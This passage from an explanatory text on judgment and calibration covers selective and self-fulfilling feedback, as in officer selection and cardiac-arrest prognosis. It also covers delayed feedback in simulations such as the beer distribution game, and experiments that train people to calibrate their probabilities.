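Accountability and feedback are hard to separate in the Canadian unit because the managers who held analysts to account also reviewed and discussed their forecasts. An agency could separate them by giving a random half of its analysts regular summaries of their calibration while keeping managers' reviews the same for everyone. The summaries would make no difference if accountability had already improved calibration as much as it could. If the analysts had lacked feedback, those who learned from the summaries that they were underconfident should start giving more extreme probabilities and become better calibrated.

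No single factor in the table below explains which groups are well calibrated. Dealers get the fastest feedback but are no better calibrated than lay people. Bridge experts are well calibrated even though they rarely state probabilities. The cue validity entries are rough, especially for lawyers, because researchers have seldom measured cue validity separately from the professionals' success.

| Group | Cue validity | Outcome feedback | Practice in stating numbers | Accountability for the estimate | Calibration |
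|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters (next-day rain) | High | Complete, within a day or two | Daily | Public forecasts and official checks | Good |
| Bridge experts | High | Complete, within minutes | Little | Indirect, through the score | Good |
| Bridge amateurs | High | Complete, within minutes | Little | Indirect, through the score | Overconfident by about 11 points |
| Clinicians (pneumonia) | Moderate | Often missing or skewed | Little | Indirect, through treatment | Estimates far too high |
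| Lawyers | Uncertain | Months later, often compared with a misremembered goal | Some | To clients, who may want confidence | Overconfident by about 7 points |
| Finance executives | Very low for returns | Public, after a year | Some, in surveys | Little | 80% ranges contain about a third of outcomes |
| Blackjack dealers | High (fixed odds) | Complete, within minutes | Little | None | No better than lay people |
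| Canadian intelligence analysts | High over months | Informal, mostly within a year | Routine | To managers and officials | Fairly good, underconfident by about 8 points |
| Tetlock's political experts | Low over years | Often years later | Some, in the study | Little, because they were anonymous | Overconfident |

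## Feedback that arrives only for some decisions or is caused by them

Few of the professionals discussed so far ever saw a summary of their own accuracy. Daniel Kahneman did, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army in the 1950s. He assessed candidates for officer training using field tests, other observations and an interview. Kahneman and Klein write that he felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could predict how that candidate would do in training and in combat. Statistics from the officer training school then showed that the assessments had negligible validity, but he remained just as convinced that he understood each case. He called this the illusion of validity, meaning more confidence in a judgment than its record of accuracy justifies.

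*On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973) reports a more favorable figure for the army's selection board, a correlation of 0.20 to 0.40 between predictions and results. The board's experienced officers observed candidates for several days and, for a study of more than 200 cases, predicted the final grade of everyone they passed. If the correlation is 0.3, candidates who look two standard deviations better than average will finish, on average, only 0.6 standard deviations better. The predictions should therefore have clustered around the middle, but they were spread out almost exactly like the real grades, except that the officers predicted too few failures. The officers predicted this way even though they all knew the research on how weak their predictions were.

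Both figures probably understate the board's skill somewhat, because only candidates who passed could earn a grade. If the board had correctly turned away the worst candidates, the statistics would not show the benefit. Even so, the officers made predictions as if they were almost certain to be right.

### Why the statistics did not help

Kahneman and Tversky explained that confidence comes from the consistency of the evidence, an explanation Kahneman and Klein later repeated. People are surer that a student will average a B if they see two B grades than if they see an A and a C. To test this, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict college grades from pairs of aptitude tests, and told them that all the tests predicted grades equally well. In one pair the two tests usually agreed, and in the other they were unrelated. People were more confident when predicting from the pair that agreed.

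They had it backwards, because a second test that repeats the first adds little. Suppose each test has a correlation of 0.4 with grades. Two uncorrelated tests, properly combined, have a correlation of 0.57 with grades, but if the tests have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the combination reaches only 0.42. An officer's dozens of impressions of a candidate all come from one observer over the same few days, so they will tend to agree whether or not they are right. Kahneman and Tversky add that people are most confident about extreme predictions, which are the most likely to be far off.

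This could explain why the statistics had so little effect. They described the assessments as a group, while the feeling of certainty came from each candidate's story, which remained coherent. Fischhoff and Slovic (1978), in *A Little Learning*, found something similar with tasks they had chosen for being nearly impossible. People who guessed from price charts whether stocks had gone on to rise or fall were right less than half the time, but their average confidence was about 65%. In another task, involving children's drawings, average confidence was about 67%. When the researchers told new participants that this task was virtually impossible, average confidence was still about 63%, although these participants were right about half the time.

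### Einhorn and Hogarth's model

Most people who choose among applicants, patients or investments see only what becomes of the ones they accept. In 1978 Einhorn and Hogarth built a model of how confidence grows under these conditions, to explain why people trust their judgment so much when it keeps proving poor in studies. Hogarth later distinguished kind from wicked environments.

A simplified version needs three quantities. The base rate, b, is the share of all applicants who would succeed if accepted. The selection rate, s, is the share whom the assessor accepts. The validity of the judgment, r, is the correlation between acceptance and the ability to succeed, which is zero for an assessor with no skill. Then

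success rate among the accepted = b + r × √(b(1 − b)(1 − s)/s)

If r is zero, the second term is zero and the success rate equals the base rate. If r is positive, the success rate is higher than the base rate, and it increases as the assessor becomes more selective.

Suppose 70% of 1,000 applicants would succeed. An assessor with no skill accepts 200 and sees 140 of them do well. Random selection would produce the same record, even though it looks respectable. The 800 rejected applicants include another 560 who would have succeeded, but the assessor never learns about them.

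Acceptance can also change the outcome, because accepted applicants may get training, money, encouragement or a prestigious name on their résumés. If these benefits add 15 percentage points to their chance of success, the same assessor sees 170 successes out of 200. The table compares this record with three others.

| Assessor | Base rate | Validity (r) | Boost from acceptance | Successes among 200 accepted | Rejected applicants who would have succeeded without a boost |
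|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 70% | 0 | None | 140 | 560 |
| No skill, acceptance helps | 70% | 0 | 15 points | 170 | 560 |
| Some skill | 70% | 0.16 | None | 170 | 530 |
| Considerable skill, difficult field | 10% | 0.40 | None | 68 | 32 |

Nobody could tell the second assessor from the third by looking at the people they accepted. The fourth is the best judge, having found 68 of the 100 applicants who could succeed, but two thirds of the people that assessor accepted fail. An honest person with that record might well conclude that they could not recognize talent.

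In Einhorn and Hogarth's model, confidence depends on the amount of experience and on how often, and how strongly, people feel their successes and failures. In the simplest case, each success adds one unit of confidence and each failure removes w units. If p is the success rate among those accepted, confidence changes by n × (p − w(1 − p)) over n acceptances. At a success rate of 70%, confidence grows as long as a failure counts for less than two and a third times as much as a success. At 85%, the limit rises to five and two thirds. Skill affects confidence only through p, so an easy field or a boost to those accepted can raise confidence just as much.

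In a later review, *Behavioral Decision Theory*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) report that in the model, overconfidence in poor judgment could arise and persist under a wide range of conditions. The result shows what could happen if people learn in roughly this way, but not how much of any real profession's overconfidence has this cause.

Selective feedback also hides the half of the calibration curve that covers rejected applicants. Suppose the unskilled assessor gives each accepted applicant a 70% chance of success and each rejected applicant a 20% chance. Among the accepted, 70% succeed, so the forecasts that can be checked are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.21. But 70% of the rejected applicants would have succeeded too, so their forecasts were far too low. The Brier score for all 1,000 forecasts is 0.41, worse than the 0.21 that anyone could get by giving every applicant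 a 70% chance.

### Judgments that make themselves come true

When a judgment affects the outcome, even complete records can mislead. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter in a busy restaurant who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. If better service brings bigger tips, the tips will match his predictions even if he has no ability to pick out good tippers. He sees every tip right away, but he doesn't see how much his favored customers would have left after poor service, or the others after good service.

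The physician who spread typhoid, mentioned earlier as Hogarth's example of misleading feedback, is an extreme case. According to Kahneman and Klein, he checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues and did not wash his hands in between. Even a record of every patient's outcome would have strengthened his reputation, because he infected the patients he picked out. To discover that he was spreading the disease, someone would have had to stop him from touching the patients he suspected, or have him touch some he didn't.

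Intensive care doctors' predictions can affect the outcomes used to judge them. Many patients remain in a coma after their hearts are restarted, and doctors have to judge whether they will ever wake. If the prognosis is poor, the doctors and the family often decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. Suppose a doctor gives 100 such patients a 2% chance of recovery when their true chance is 12%. If all of them then come off life support, none recovers, and the doctor's estimate looks slightly too high even though it was too low.

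In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how many patients might have recovered. Of 2,391 comatose patients at one center in Pittsburgh, 620 woke and left the hospital. Another 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis, and 564 died of organ failure or a second cardiac arrest, some perhaps after less aggressive treatment than they could have had. If all of these uncertain deaths are counted as possible recoveries, the share of good outcomes could be anywhere from 26% to 86%, which is too wide a range to be useful.

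So Elmer and colleagues had 38 international experts review the 1,431 uncertain cases, in groups of three or four, and estimate each patient's chance of waking and leaving the hospital if treatment had continued. In 63.8% of the cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more. It is easy to read too much into this figure, because a case counted if just one relatively hopeful expert's estimate met a very low threshold. All the experts put the chance at 1% or more in 15.9% of the cases. At least one expert put it at 10% or more in 14.2% of the cases, and all of them did in only 18 cases.

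The experts' estimates could be too high or too low. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made the deaths look inevitable. They had also trained in hospitals where the same thing happens, so, as Elmer and colleagues acknowledge, they had developed their expertise without the feedback that would have corrected it. The researchers included 30 patients who had recovered in the reviews, without revealing their outcomes, and none of the experts' estimates for these patients fell below the 25% to 50% band. This shows only that the experts could recognize patients who clearly would recover, not that their estimates near zero were right.

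The timing of the withdrawals is a more worrying hint. Half of the withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis took place within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, and a quarter within 37 hours. Among the patients who recovered, a quarter took more than 91 hours to wake. The patients who died were generally in worse condition, but some of those who eventually woke would have died first if their doctors had withdrawn treatment as early as was typical for the others.

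*Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a 2026 review of severe brain injuries, describes patients who survived and recovered well after their doctors delayed withdrawing treatment to allow for organ donation. Because treatment continued for a reason unrelated to the prognosis, these cases are a rare direct check on it. They show that such prognoses are sometimes wrong, but not how often.

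### When doctors keep treating

In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) studied 101 patients at eight German hospitals. All were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest, and their doctors did not withdraw life support during the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome (moderate disability at worst) and 43 had died.

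The researchers checked how well the standard warning signs had predicted these outcomes. In the first week, individual signs could be badly misleading. Of the 29 patients with good outcomes whose eye reflexes doctors had tested, five had none. By the end of the second week, 16 patients had two or more bad signs, and none of them had a good outcome. With only 16 patients, this would still happen one time in 20 if the true recovery rate were about 17%. But Goetze and colleagues point out that a South Korean registry and an Italian study, both from settings where doctors rarely or never withdrew life support, also found no good outcomes among patients with two bad signs.

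The study excluded 39 patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support early. Their test results were at least as bad as those of the patients who did poorly under continued treatment. Excluding them therefore probably didn't make the results too pessimistic, and most of the withdrawals were probably not mistakes. A self-fulfilling prophecy can be correct, and doctors who act on several bad signs after two weeks may be right nearly every time. But their own records would look the same if they were right less often. This is also true of doctors who act on one bad sign after two days.

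### How people fill the gaps

A person who never sees what became of rejected applicants has to assume something about them. They could treat the accepted applicants as typical of everybody, ignore the missing cases, or imagine how those cases would have turned out. Elwin and colleagues (2007), in *Constructivist Coding*, tested how people learn to make decisions from selective feedback. Selective feedback did not worsen their performance. They also learned a reconstruction that drew on their general knowledge of the task, rather than a plain record of the outcomes they had seen.

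Henriksson and colleagues (2010) followed this up with three experiments on what people store in memory when they don't see the outcome. Their results favored the idea that people store the outcome they think most likely, much as if they had seen it.

Remembering rejected applicants as failures is often sensible. If an assessor is good at the job, most of them really would have failed, so this is closer to the truth than assuming they were like the accepted ones. But bad judges who do this also count every rejection as correct. The unskilled assessor who accepts 200 applicants and sees 140 succeed will remember the other 800 as correct rejections, which makes 940 right decisions out of 1,000. The true number is 380, because only 240 of the rejected applicants would have failed. The mechanism implies this much inflation when skill is absent, but neither set of experiments shows it in professionals.

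Getting no feedback at all may instead lower confidence. In *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* (2019), people did equally well with and without feedback, but underestimated their performance when they got none. This fits Einhorn and Hogarth's model, in which confidence comes from a steady run of visible successes, because a person who sees no outcomes has no such run. However, the experiments were short and the tasks simple, and someone who has worked without feedback for twenty years may have found other reasons to feel confident.

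Missing outcomes also prevent people from correcting low opinions of the options they avoid. Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. For example, an employer might hire one graduate from each of ten equally good colleges, whose graduates each have a 70% chance of succeeding. About three of these hires will fail. If the employer then stops recruiting from their colleges, it will keep underrating them because it gets no new evidence about them, while further hires from the other seven will gradually correct any overestimate of those colleges.

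People can often allow for selection if something draws their attention to it. Enke, an economist at Harvard, found in experiments with biased samples of information that many participants overlooked the selection when the task was moderately complex, but most of them corrected the mistake after a simple hint. Showing them the conflicting beliefs of participants who had reasoned better was not enough. A hint can help people doubt a flattering record, but it doesn't supply the missing outcomes.

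### Accepting some cases at random

The most reliable way to learn how rejected cases would have turned out is to accept some of them. An employer could fill 150 of 200 places by judgment and draw the other 50 at random from all the applicants. Everyone hired gets the same training and encouragement, so any boost from acceptance raises both groups equally and doesn't affect the difference between them. If the chosen applicants do no better than the random ones, the assessor has no detectable skill. This works only if supervisors don't know how each person was selected, since otherwise they may favor the chosen ones.

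The number of successes lost by filling places at random depends on how good the assessor's judgment is. If the assessor has no skill, none are lost, because the chosen applicants would have done no better. If the assessor's validity is 0.2, about 88% of the chosen applicants will succeed, compared with 70% of the random ones, so filling 50 places at random loses about nine successes. An employer with this many cases would usually detect a gap of that size, but would usually miss a gap of five points. Small employers would need years to collect enough cases.

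Einhorn and Hogarth propose the same experiment for the waiter, who could give poor service to some customers he expects to tip well and good service to some he doesn't. He would lose money if his judgment was accurate, and they doubt that people who understand this would choose to learn. Their doubt is reasonable, because the people most convinced of their skill expect to lose the most by running the experiment and to learn the least from it.

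In medicine, collecting the missing feedback can cause unacceptable harm. No one would withdraw life support at random, and the nearest ethical equivalent, continuing it for everyone, is hard on patients and families. In the German study, two patients had a poor outcome for every one who did well, and some of the survivors were severely disabled. Some patients would also have refused such treatment, and researchers can't override their wishes to improve the data.

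### Following up the rejected cases

An organization can find out what happened to the cases it turned down instead of accepting more of them. This works best when the decision doesn't affect the outcome. Ordering an X-ray doesn't change whether a patient has pneumonia, so a clinic could X-ray every patient with a cough for a few months to see which cases its doctors miss. This would have directly addressed the problem in the clinic that Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski studied, where doctors had learned the wrong signs from the patients they chose to X-ray. The extra X-rays cost money and expose some healthy people to a little unnecessary radiation.

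Following up rejected applicants works much less well when acceptance helps people succeed. In the example with the 15-point boost, 85% of accepted applicants do well, and an employer who traced the rejected ones might find that 70% of them did well elsewhere. The employer would probably attribute the difference to good selection, although the boost caused all of it. Rejected applicants also end up in different jobs, where success may mean something else, and those who answer the employer's inquiry are unlikely to be typical.

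If the outcome can never exist, expert opinion is about the only substitute. The Pittsburgh reviews took 1,032 hours of experts' time, or about 43 minutes per patient, and produced estimates that nobody can check. The reviews are still useful for finding the cases where experts disagree, which were almost half of the total.

### Keeping the judgment from those who act on it

A judgment can't cause its own outcome if nobody acts on it. The selection board could have sealed its predicted grades until the end of officer training, so that instructors could not treat the favorites differently. This would take almost no effort, because the board has already made its decision and no longer needs the grades. However, it would test only whether the board can rank the people it accepted, not whether it judged the rejected candidates correctly.

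It is much harder to withhold a judgment from decision-makers when it is meant to guide their decision. Goetze and colleagues could not withhold test results from doctors and families because the tests were part of routine care. Some earlier studies did blind the treating doctors to particular tests. Blinding protects the research but leaves the people who must decide with less information, which is hard to justify if the test is any good.

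A milder arrangement separates the person who makes the prognosis from the people who act on it. The protocol for a clinical trial of fever treatment after cardiac arrest, *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* (2025), assigns the prognosis to an outside physician who doesn't know which treatment the patient received and makes no recommendation about withdrawing life support. Doctors generally may not withdraw it for an expected poor outcome before that assessment, which takes place at least 72 hours after the patient joins the trial. The blinding keeps hopes for one treatment from influencing the prognosis, and the wait prevents the earliest withdrawals. But the treating team can still withdraw life support because of the prognosis, and then the outside physician won't find out whether the patient would have woken.

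## Simulated systems in which consequences are delayed

A simulation can isolate the effect of delay, which the comparison of pediatricians' predictions for X-rays and throat cultures couldn't do. Researchers who write the rules of an imaginary firm can lengthen one delay, keep everything else the same, and calculate how well a sensible policy would have done. Players also eventually see every consequence, unlike an employer who never learns what became of rejected applicants. But these experiments mostly measure decisions rather than stated probabilities, so they test whether people learn how a system works without producing calibration curves.

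### The beer distribution game

MIT developed the beer distribution game to teach management students. Sterman (1987) used it as an experiment in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, which appeared as a journal article in 1989. Four players form a supply chain in which a retailer buys from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor, and the distributor from a factory. Each week, players receive beer, ship what their customer has ordered, and decide how much more to order. Each week, a case in stock costs 50 cents and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. Beer arrives about four weeks after a player orders it, or three weeks at the factory, and later if the supplier has run out. Teammates may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what the public buys.

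Each player starts with 12 cases, and the public buys four cases a week. In week 5 it starts buying eight a week and continues until the game ends at about week 36. This increase is the only outside disturbance.

Orders nevertheless swung widely, and the swings grew at each step up the chain. On average, retailers' orders peaked at 15 cases a week, wholesalers' at 19, distributors' at 27 and factories' at 32. Players ran out of beer, ordered heavily, and then received far more than they could sell. Teams' costs averaged $2,028, about ten times Sterman's benchmark of $204.

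The game is too complex for anyone to calculate perfect play, so Sterman compared the players with a computer that followed a simple ordering rule and had no more information than they did. But he set the rule by searching for the settings that cost least in this same game, so the benchmark benefited from some hindsight and the tenfold gap probably overstates the players' mistakes. On the other hand, Sterman kept only 11 of 48 games because the records of the others contained too many errors, and the most expensive games were slightly more likely to have such errors.

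### How ignoring goods on order creates a cycle

Sterman proposed that players start from the demand they expect and then adjust for two gaps:

order = expected demand + a × (target stock − stock) + a × b × (target on order − on order)

Stock here means cases in hand minus cases owed, and an order can't be less than zero. The share of the stock gap that the player tries to close each week is a, and the weight the player gives to goods on order is b. If b is 1, a case on its way counts as much as a case in the warehouse. If b is 0, the player forgets each order until it arrives. Sterman's example is a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes.

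A simplified example shows how much b matters. Suppose customers buy eight cases every week, beer arrives three weeks after a player orders it, and the player wants 12 cases in stock but has none. Both players in the table try to close the whole stock gap at once (a = 1), but one ignores goods on order and the other counts them fully.

| Week | Arrivals, goods on order ignored | Stock | Order | Stock, goods on order counted | Order |
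|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 20 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 20 | 36 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 36 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 11 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | −4 | 24 | 12 | 8 |

The player who ignores goods on order is 12 cases short and orders those 12 cases three times. Stock climbs to three times the target, so the player orders nothing for five weeks, and by week 12 customers are waiting for beer again. If the player continues this way, stock reaches 44 cases in week 17, so the swings are growing. The player's supplier receives orders for 20 cases, then none, then 24, although the public has bought eight cases every week.

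Sterman estimated a and b for each of his 44 players. His rule accounted for 71% of the variation in the average player's orders. The best value of b, the weight given to goods on order, was 1, but the players' average was 0.34, and only five had a b above two thirds.

The factory player on the Grizzly team ignored goods already on order (b = 0) and tried to close about two thirds of the gap between desired and actual stock each week. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, this player's orders rose from 4 to 50. The factory later held 69 cases while the distributor was ordering about five a week. The factory player on another team, Suds, fully counted goods on order. The Suds distributor's orders peaked at 50 cases, but the factory player's orders swung less than the distributor's.

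### What the players blamed

After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what they thought the public had bought. Most drew a wave that rose from four cases a week to somewhere between 12 and 40 and then fell steeply. Many were shocked to learn the truth, and some didn't believe it. Few suggested that their own decisions had caused the swings.

Sterman calls such errors misperceptions of feedback, using "feedback" in the engineer's sense of the way a person's actions change the conditions that person later faces. Players had plenty of outcome feedback, since they recorded their stock and orders every week, but they drew the wrong lesson from it. When asked how they could do better, many said they needed better forecasts of demand. The table shows, however, that a perfect forecast would not have saved a player who ignored goods on order.

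The players' mistake was partly reasonable. A factory player sees only the distributor's orders, and if those rise from 4 to 20 and then fall to 5, the player will naturally suppose that the public's purchases did the same. Players at the factory and distributor positions tended to draw the largest waves. Still, this mistake could keep bad results from lowering a person's confidence, because a manager who blames a loss on fickle customers has little reason to doubt their own judgment.

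### Known demand and distrust between players

Perhaps players ordered too much because they didn't know what the public would buy. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed part of this uncertainty by telling players the range and likelihood of customer demand, and players still gave goods on order too little weight. ("Bullwhip effect" is the usual name for the growth of swings along a supply chain.)

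In the experiment reported in *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (Croson, Donohue and colleagues, 2014), the public bought four cases of beer every week. The researchers announced this, displayed it on every screen and used a quiz to check that players understood it. The supply chain also started with exactly the beer it needed. A team would have had no costs if everyone had ordered four cases every week, but the median team's costs were $9,151.

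Some players wrote afterwards that they knew four was the right order but didn't trust their teammates to place it, so they ordered extra as a buffer. The researchers call the danger that teammates won't order correctly coordination risk. It could make heavy ordering sensible for an individual, in which case we would learn little from the game about how people understand delays. To test this, the researchers announced the best ordering rule to everybody in one condition. In another, they also replaced each person's three teammates with computers that followed the rule. In a third, players received no advice but started with 12 extra cases each.

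| Condition | Typical spread of orders (median standard deviation) | Median weight on goods on order (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Known, constant demand | 15.7 | 0.08 |
| Best rule announced | 5.4 | 0.10 |
| Best rule announced, computers as teammates | 1.7 | 0.14 |
| Known demand, 12 extra cases each | 3.8 | 0.24 |

People with computers as teammates always received steady orders, so the spread of 1.7 in their own orders should be compared with the 3.9 for retailers in the basic condition. Even on that comparison, distrust clearly accounts for much of the instability. Players who had a buffer, or who had reason to trust the others, reacted less strongly to shortages.

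Distrust doesn't explain why people neglected goods on order. Even though the announced rule explicitly included those goods, the weight people gave them hardly changed, and none of the differences in weight between the basic condition and the others was statistically significant. The estimates are rough where orders barely varied, which was the case for many people with computer teammates. But only nine of the 40 people with computer teammates ordered four cases every week, although all 40 knew the rule, the demand and what their teammates would do. Some of the others may just have been bored or curious.

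Better information about the rest of the chain helps less reliably. Croson and Donohue found that swings in orders shrank when players could see everyone's stock. *Replication Report for “Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect”* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) describes a repetition with 484 students. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the median variance of orders was 30.9 without the information and 19.8 with it. At the University of Texas at Dallas, the figures were 20.5 and 17.6, a difference that could easily be chance.

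### Consequences that are late, credited to the wrong cause or left out

Delay could keep people from learning in three ways. The consequence of one decision may not have arrived when the next is due, as when people rate advice before anyone has acted on it. When it does arrive, they may attribute it to the wrong decision. Or their mental model of the system may leave out how the effects of their own actions come back to them, so they never look for a connection.

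When one person controls the whole simulated system, distrust between players cannot affect the results. *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989) describes an experiment of this kind, in which people managed a stock while Diehl varied the strength and delay of their decisions' side effects. *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995) built on that task. Croson and colleagues report that people gave too little weight to goods on order in the 1995 experiment as well. Brehmer studied people directing crews against simulated forest fires. *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, by Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, cites both lines of work as evidence that delays make decisions worse. But poor performance under delay is compatible with all three explanations.

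Rahmandad and colleagues simulated the learners as well as the task to separate the effect of delay from that of wrongly assigned credit. Four computer programs divided a fixed budget of effort among three activities. The simplest repeated whatever had worked before. The most sophisticated started with the correct form of the equation linking effort to results and only had to estimate its parameters. When effort produced results immediately, all four ended with between 94% and nearly 100% of the best possible result. A program that picked a division at random and never changed it would have averaged 74.5%.

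The researchers then delayed the payoff from the most important activity by up to 16 periods, while the programs still treated it as immediate. As the delay grew, all four programs came to perform worse than random choice because they attributed current results to current effort rather than to earlier effort. Many settled on a poor division of effort and stopped searching, as if they had found the best one.

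*Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (2009), the published version of the study, reports that the programs reliably found the best division when they knew the correct length of the delay. In this simple, stable system, then, delay did little harm to a learner that knew its length. The programs could not question their assumption about the delay, but a person might eventually notice that something was wrong.

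Real managers don't always notice the delayed effects of their decisions. The simulation grew out of fieldwork at a manufacturing company, where managers who were short of output could press workers to produce more or give them time for maintenance and improvement. Suppose a month of pressure adds 10 units of output at once but reduces output by four units in each of the next five months because machines break down. The company loses 10 units overall. But output in the month of pressure is always higher than it would otherwise have been, and when it falls later, more pressure raises it again. Rahmandad and colleagues report that managers in this position came to believe that pressure worked, that improvement programs did not, and that workers were lazy.

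Knowing that a delay exists is evidently easier than allowing for it week after week while also deciding what to do next. Most of the beer players left their own influence out of their drawings, which is consistent with an incomplete mental model. If that were the only problem, explaining the system should fix it, but Croson and colleagues' players still neglected goods on order after being told the right rule. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002), people's written reasons for their decisions showed that they were aware of what made the task complex but couldn't deal with it, whichever of two formats presented their results.

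### How much practice helped

The beer game is weak evidence about the effects of long experience. A full swing in orders took 21 weeks on average, so players saw fewer than two full swings before the game ended. Paich and Sterman (1992), in *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, gave participants more time. They also chose a task that suited their participants, because people in many earlier experiments, including those on forest fires, had no relevant training.

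The participants were 122 MIT students, most of whom had several years of business experience. Each launched an imaginary product and managed it for ten simulated years. Each quarter, they set its price and their target factory capacity. Happy buyers told other people about the product, so sales could grow very fast. Once nearly everyone who wanted the product had it, sales fell to the level of replacement purchases. New capacity took about a year to build, so capacity ordered during the boom could arrive during the bust.

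According to one student's log, the student expanded capacity to 500,000 units and vowed never to add more. The student then expanded to a million with the same vow, then to 1.5 million, and then to five million. Sales collapsed soon afterwards, and by quarter 21 the firm had lost $475 million.

Paich and Sterman compared the students with a deliberately naive rule. It targeted a 50% market share, extrapolated recent growth, and set the price at cost plus 25%. It did not account for market saturation, yet it beat the students in 87% of games.

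Students played five times, in markets that differed in the strength of word of mouth and in how often buyers needed replacements. With practice, average profits rose from 13% of the naive rule's in the first game to 63% in the fifth, although they had stopped improving by then. Only 17% of students beat the rule in their last game.

Practice did not noticeably help students in the markets with the strongest feedback (again in the engineer's sense). In the hardest market, with strong word of mouth and few replacement sales, the average student lost $121 million, while the naive rule made $229 million. In the easiest, the average student made $605 million and the rule made $922 million. Paich and Sterman found no sign that experience narrowed this difference between markets, but results varied so much from student to student that the study could have missed a small improvement.

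The students' decisions suggest why. Over the five games, they paid less attention to current sales and relied more on their memory of the market's size in earlier games. This worked because the number of potential buyers was the same every time. In Hogarth's terms, the students learned a feature of the practice setting that would be missing from most settings where they might later apply the lesson. A manager launching a new kind of product would gain little from knowing the size of the market for the last one.

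Because the time needed to build capacity never changed, this experiment couldn't show whether practice removes the effect of a delay. An online experiment, *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, came closer to testing this. Its 249 participants each ran a simulated service firm, which could either keep labor cheap or invest in a skilled and well-paid workforce. The skilled workforce was 50% more profitable in the long run, but its costs came before the gains. Participants practiced for four rounds of 24 simulated quarters and then chose a final strategy. Those who had faced longer delays chose strategies that were further from the better one and would have earned less. This agrees with the theories' prediction that delay impairs learning even when the link between action and outcome is stable. The effect was modest, though, since delay, noise and the participants' backgrounds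 together explained at most 7% of the variation in their choices and results.

### Students and working managers

Most participants in these experiments were students, who might lack experience. Sterman's sample included executives, some of them senior managers at a large computer firm, but its 11 teams were too few to compare executives reliably with students.

Sterman also doubted that a real manager forgets about goods on order. He thought the same problem arises in real industries because each firm knows its own plans but not its competitors'. Ten developers may each see a shortage of offices and start a building without knowing about the other nine. American production figures from 1947 to 1987 show larger swings in materials than in consumer goods, as in the game. But this pattern can have other causes. Croson and colleagues point out that firms may sensibly order in large batches,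 stock up during promotions, or ask for more than they need when they expect a shortage.

*Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2020) provides the best evidence about professionals, from two experiments with a simulated service firm. Longer delays pushed both experienced managers and members of the general public toward strategies that produced quick results, even when these strategies were worse. Managers were also more confident in the strategies they had favored from the start. When the simulated firm didn't work the way the managers expected, they did worse than people without their experience.

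## Experiments that give judges feedback on their accuracy

The people who ran simulated firms saw the results of their decisions, but nobody showed them how their confidence compared with their accuracy. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people that comparison. Participants answered 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions and said how likely each of their answers was to be right. An experimenter then spent five to ten minutes taking them through their calibration curve and scores. Some participants completed 11 of these sessions and others completed three.

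Their calibration clearly improved, but nearly all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several other tasks involving probabilities, and not at all to two more. People rarely learn a skill in one round, so these judges had probably learned something simple, such as to say 85% when they felt certain. Judge B could turn into Judge A this way without learning anything about the events. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) reports that the training did not improve discrimination, another name for resolution.

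A calibration score can therefore improve for different reasons. People may just be stating lower numbers, which helps only if they would otherwise be overconfident. They may also have become better at telling likely cases from unlikely ones, which a researcher can check by computing resolution separately. To find out whether either benefit carries over to other work, researchers have to test people on a different task, preferably some time later.

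### Trained people several months later

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, retested 15 of the people they had trained three months to a year earlier. The test had 500 questions about populations, distances and dates. Twelve untrained people and eight researchers who had read the literature on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, also took it.

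| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Average overconfidence (negative means underconfidence) | 5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Calibration error | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Share of answers called certain | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of those that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Rise in confidence for every 10-point rise in accuracy | 3.7 points | 3.0 points | 6.0 points |

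The trained group was the best calibrated, which suggests that the training had lasted, but the last row of the table makes this result less impressive. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff divided the questions into hard and easy ones by how far apart the two populations, distances or dates were. Ideally, confidence would rise as much as accuracy from the hard questions to the easy ones. The trained people's confidence rose less than a third as much as their accuracy, which was no better than the untrained people's result.

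The trained people seem to have become less confident about everything. That made them well calibrated on this test because it happened to be about as hard as the questions they had trained on. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warned that this coincidence might account for the trained group's whole advantage. On an easier test, where even untrained people tend to be underconfident, the trained group's lower confidence would have made their calibration worse.

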